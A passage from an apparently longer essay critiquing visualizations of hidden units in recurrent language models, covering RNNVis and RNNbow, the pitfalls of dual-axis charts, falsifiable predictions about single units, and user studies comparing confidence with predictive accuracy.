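Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) presented a tool called RNNVis in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each unit and each word, RNNVis calculates the unit's expected response, which is the average change in its value when the network reads that word. If a unit rises by 0.2 at one "he" and by 0.4 at another, its expected response to "he" is 0.3. RNNVis then sorts units and words into groups at the same time, linking each group of units to the words that affect it most. It shows the units as blocks of small squares and the words as word clouds.

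The same calculation works for characters. For the bracket unit described earlier, whose cell state goes to 1 at "(" and back to 0 at ")", the expected response would be +1 for the opening bracket, −1 for the closing one and about 0 for the characters between them. RNNVis would link the unit to brackets, but the averages would not show that it stays on between them. If a unit rises at a character in one context and falls at it in another, the changes can also cancel out in the average.

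Ming and colleagues present two case studies, each with an expert who was also a co-author. In one, a network with 50 units sorted Yelp reviews into positive and negative. The expert noticed that "bad" and "worst" were missing from the word clouds, checked the data, and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. The word clouds helped the expert find a real problem in the data, though counting the labels would have revealed it much faster. The two accuracies would also be hard to compare if the researchers balanced the test reviews, which is unclear.

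Four other experts, two researchers and two graduate students, took a guided tour of the system, then explored the original and retrained networks and guessed which performed better. All four were right, but four people guessing at random would all be right one time in 16. There was no comparison group that made the same guess from, say, a plain list of words. All four said they understood the display after the introduction, although one had at first mistaken the groups of units for layers.

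Other tools are for finding problems during training. *RNNbow* (Cashman, Patterson and colleagues, 2018) shows how far back through the text the training signal from each wrong prediction reaches. The example is a character-level network with 100 hidden units that learns from the Linux kernel in stretches of 25 characters. The natural test would be whether people spot a badly configured network sooner with such a tool than with an ordinary loss curve.

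### Two scales in one chart

Grafeneder's bars and lines share a horizontal axis but have different vertical ones, so how well they appear to match depends partly on the choice of scales. Suppose the probability axis runs from 0 to 100% and the activation axis from −1 to +1, and a viewer compares two units with two probabilities over four characters:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
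| Unit A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability of ")" | 50% | 52% | 51% | 54% |
| Unit B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Probability of "s" | 90% | 88% | 90% | 88% |

The line for ")" looks almost flat while unit A's bars vary a lot, so the viewer would see no match. If the probability axis ran from 44.5% to 54.5% instead, the line would pass exactly through the tops of the bars. For unit B, the line for "s" stays very close to the tops of the bars on the original axes, which looks like a good match, but the probability falls every time the unit rises.

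The correlation is +1 for unit A and −1 for unit B whatever axes the chart uses, so printing it would prevent both mistakes. The chart also needs fixed axes, because a correlation of +1 doesn't show that the probability of ")" changes by only four percentage points.

The closest experiment is by Isenberg, Bezerianos and colleagues (2011), in *A Study on Dual-Scale Data Charts*. They asked 15 people to compare positions, lengths and slopes in five types of chart, in 10,800 trials altogether. In each trial, the participant estimated one quantity as a percentage of another. The average error was 6.5 percentage points for positions, 8.1 for lengths and 16 for slopes. Judging by eye whether a line and a row of bars rise together involves comparing slopes, so it is likely to be inaccurate.

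Isenberg and colleagues advise against superimposing two scales in the same area and prefer charts that show the magnified part in a separate panel. But they varied the horizontal scale of a single data set, whereas Grafeneder's chart combines two data sets with different vertical scales, so their results apply to it only by analogy. They note that several experts advise against charts with two vertical axes, or at least urge caution, but that evidence comparing such charts with the alternatives was missing. Putting the activations in a separate panel directly below the probabilities would be a sensible precaution. Viewers could still compare the two character by character, and the line could no longer touch the bars by accident.

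### Predictions that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuitions drawn from individual examples, which can create an illusion of progress. The study of single neurons is one of the two main approaches they criticize, so their argument applies directly to these charts. They want researchers to state hypotheses clearly enough that evidence could prove them wrong.

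The claim "this unit is responsible for line breaks" is too vague to test with a chart, because a viewer can defend it whatever the chart shows. If the unit's activation rises at line breaks, the viewer can call the unit active. If it falls, the viewer can say the unit switches off for line breaks, and if it does neither, the viewer can say another unit may be helping.

One defense of the charts is that someone has to notice a pattern before anyone can test it, and Strobelt and colleagues take roughly this position. They say that their tool is meant to provide clues and can't confirm or reject a hypothesis about what a model has learned. After their searches suggested that the newspaper model separates noun phrases from verb phrases, they compared the selected units for all such phrases in an annotated collection, outside the tool, and found that the two kinds of phrase did separate.

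Leavitt and Morcos would have little reason to object to using the charts for intuition, since they also recommend intuition as a starting point. The problem is that Grafeneder repeatedly writes that a chart "proves" something when she has only found a good idea to test.

For example, unit 218 in her Harry Potter model rose with the probability of a line break. Before loading a new text, a viewer could write down this prediction:

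> Unit 218's activation will be above 0.5 at least 80% of the time where the model gives a line break a probability above 50%, and at most 2% of the time elsewhere.

Suppose the new text has 1,000 characters and a line break is likely at 20 of them. The prediction requires the unit to be high at 16 or more of those 20 places and at no more than 19 of the other 980. If it is high at 18 of the 20 but also at 300 of the others, the prediction fails, and the unit may be responding to something more common, such as the ends of sentences. Without the written limit, the viewer could easily have remembered the 18 successes and kept the name.

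*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets a higher standard for claims meant to help people fix a model. They need a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. The prediction about unit 218 meets only the last requirement. The viewer could also predict that changing the unit from its usual value at line breaks to its usual value elsewhere will lower the probability of a line break by at least ten percentage points on average, and that doing the same to ten random units won't. Repeating this test on several texts would show whether the unit's role is stable.

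### Confidence and accuracy

A reader who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's written explanations helped 28 volunteers do this. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

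With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct answers out of 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth describe the accuracy gains as modest and uneven. In some cases, a plausible detail in the explanation led people to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

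A chart of a hidden unit is very different from a written explanation, but it could have the same effect. Green bars that rise at every line break look like a reason for the model's prediction, and they may make viewers more confident even if the unit doesn't affect that prediction.

Displays without any explanation can also confuse people. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), eight people saw only the words that a model had found predictive. All eight were confused, and some made up explanations that had nothing to do with how the model worked. When they also received descriptions of broader language patterns, they began to reason about those patterns instead of single words. Eight people are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are, but someone who clicks through Grafeneder's units and has to invent a name for each is in a similar position.

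*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a study design that would suit the combined chart. Its 29 participants predict an AI agent's next move, first without explanations and then with explanations from several sources, including a human expert. To test the chart, one group could see only the text and the probability lines, a second could also see the bars of a unit that affects the prediction, and a third could see the bars of a random unit instead. Everyone would then predict the model's probabilities on new text. If both kinds of bars raised confidence equally and neither raised accuracy, the bars would be persuasive without helping people understand the model.

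The test should also include questions where common sense gives the wrong answer. In Hong and Roth's study, people were already right 82% of the time on one type of question before they saw an explanation, which left little room for improvement. For Grafeneder's models, a good choice would be the earlier pair of code lines ending in "animationFrameCounter", only one of which has an open bracket. Someone who knows about the 20-character window would predict the same probability of ")" after both lines, while someone who has only learned from the charts that the model closes brackets would expect a much higher probability after the line with the open bracket.
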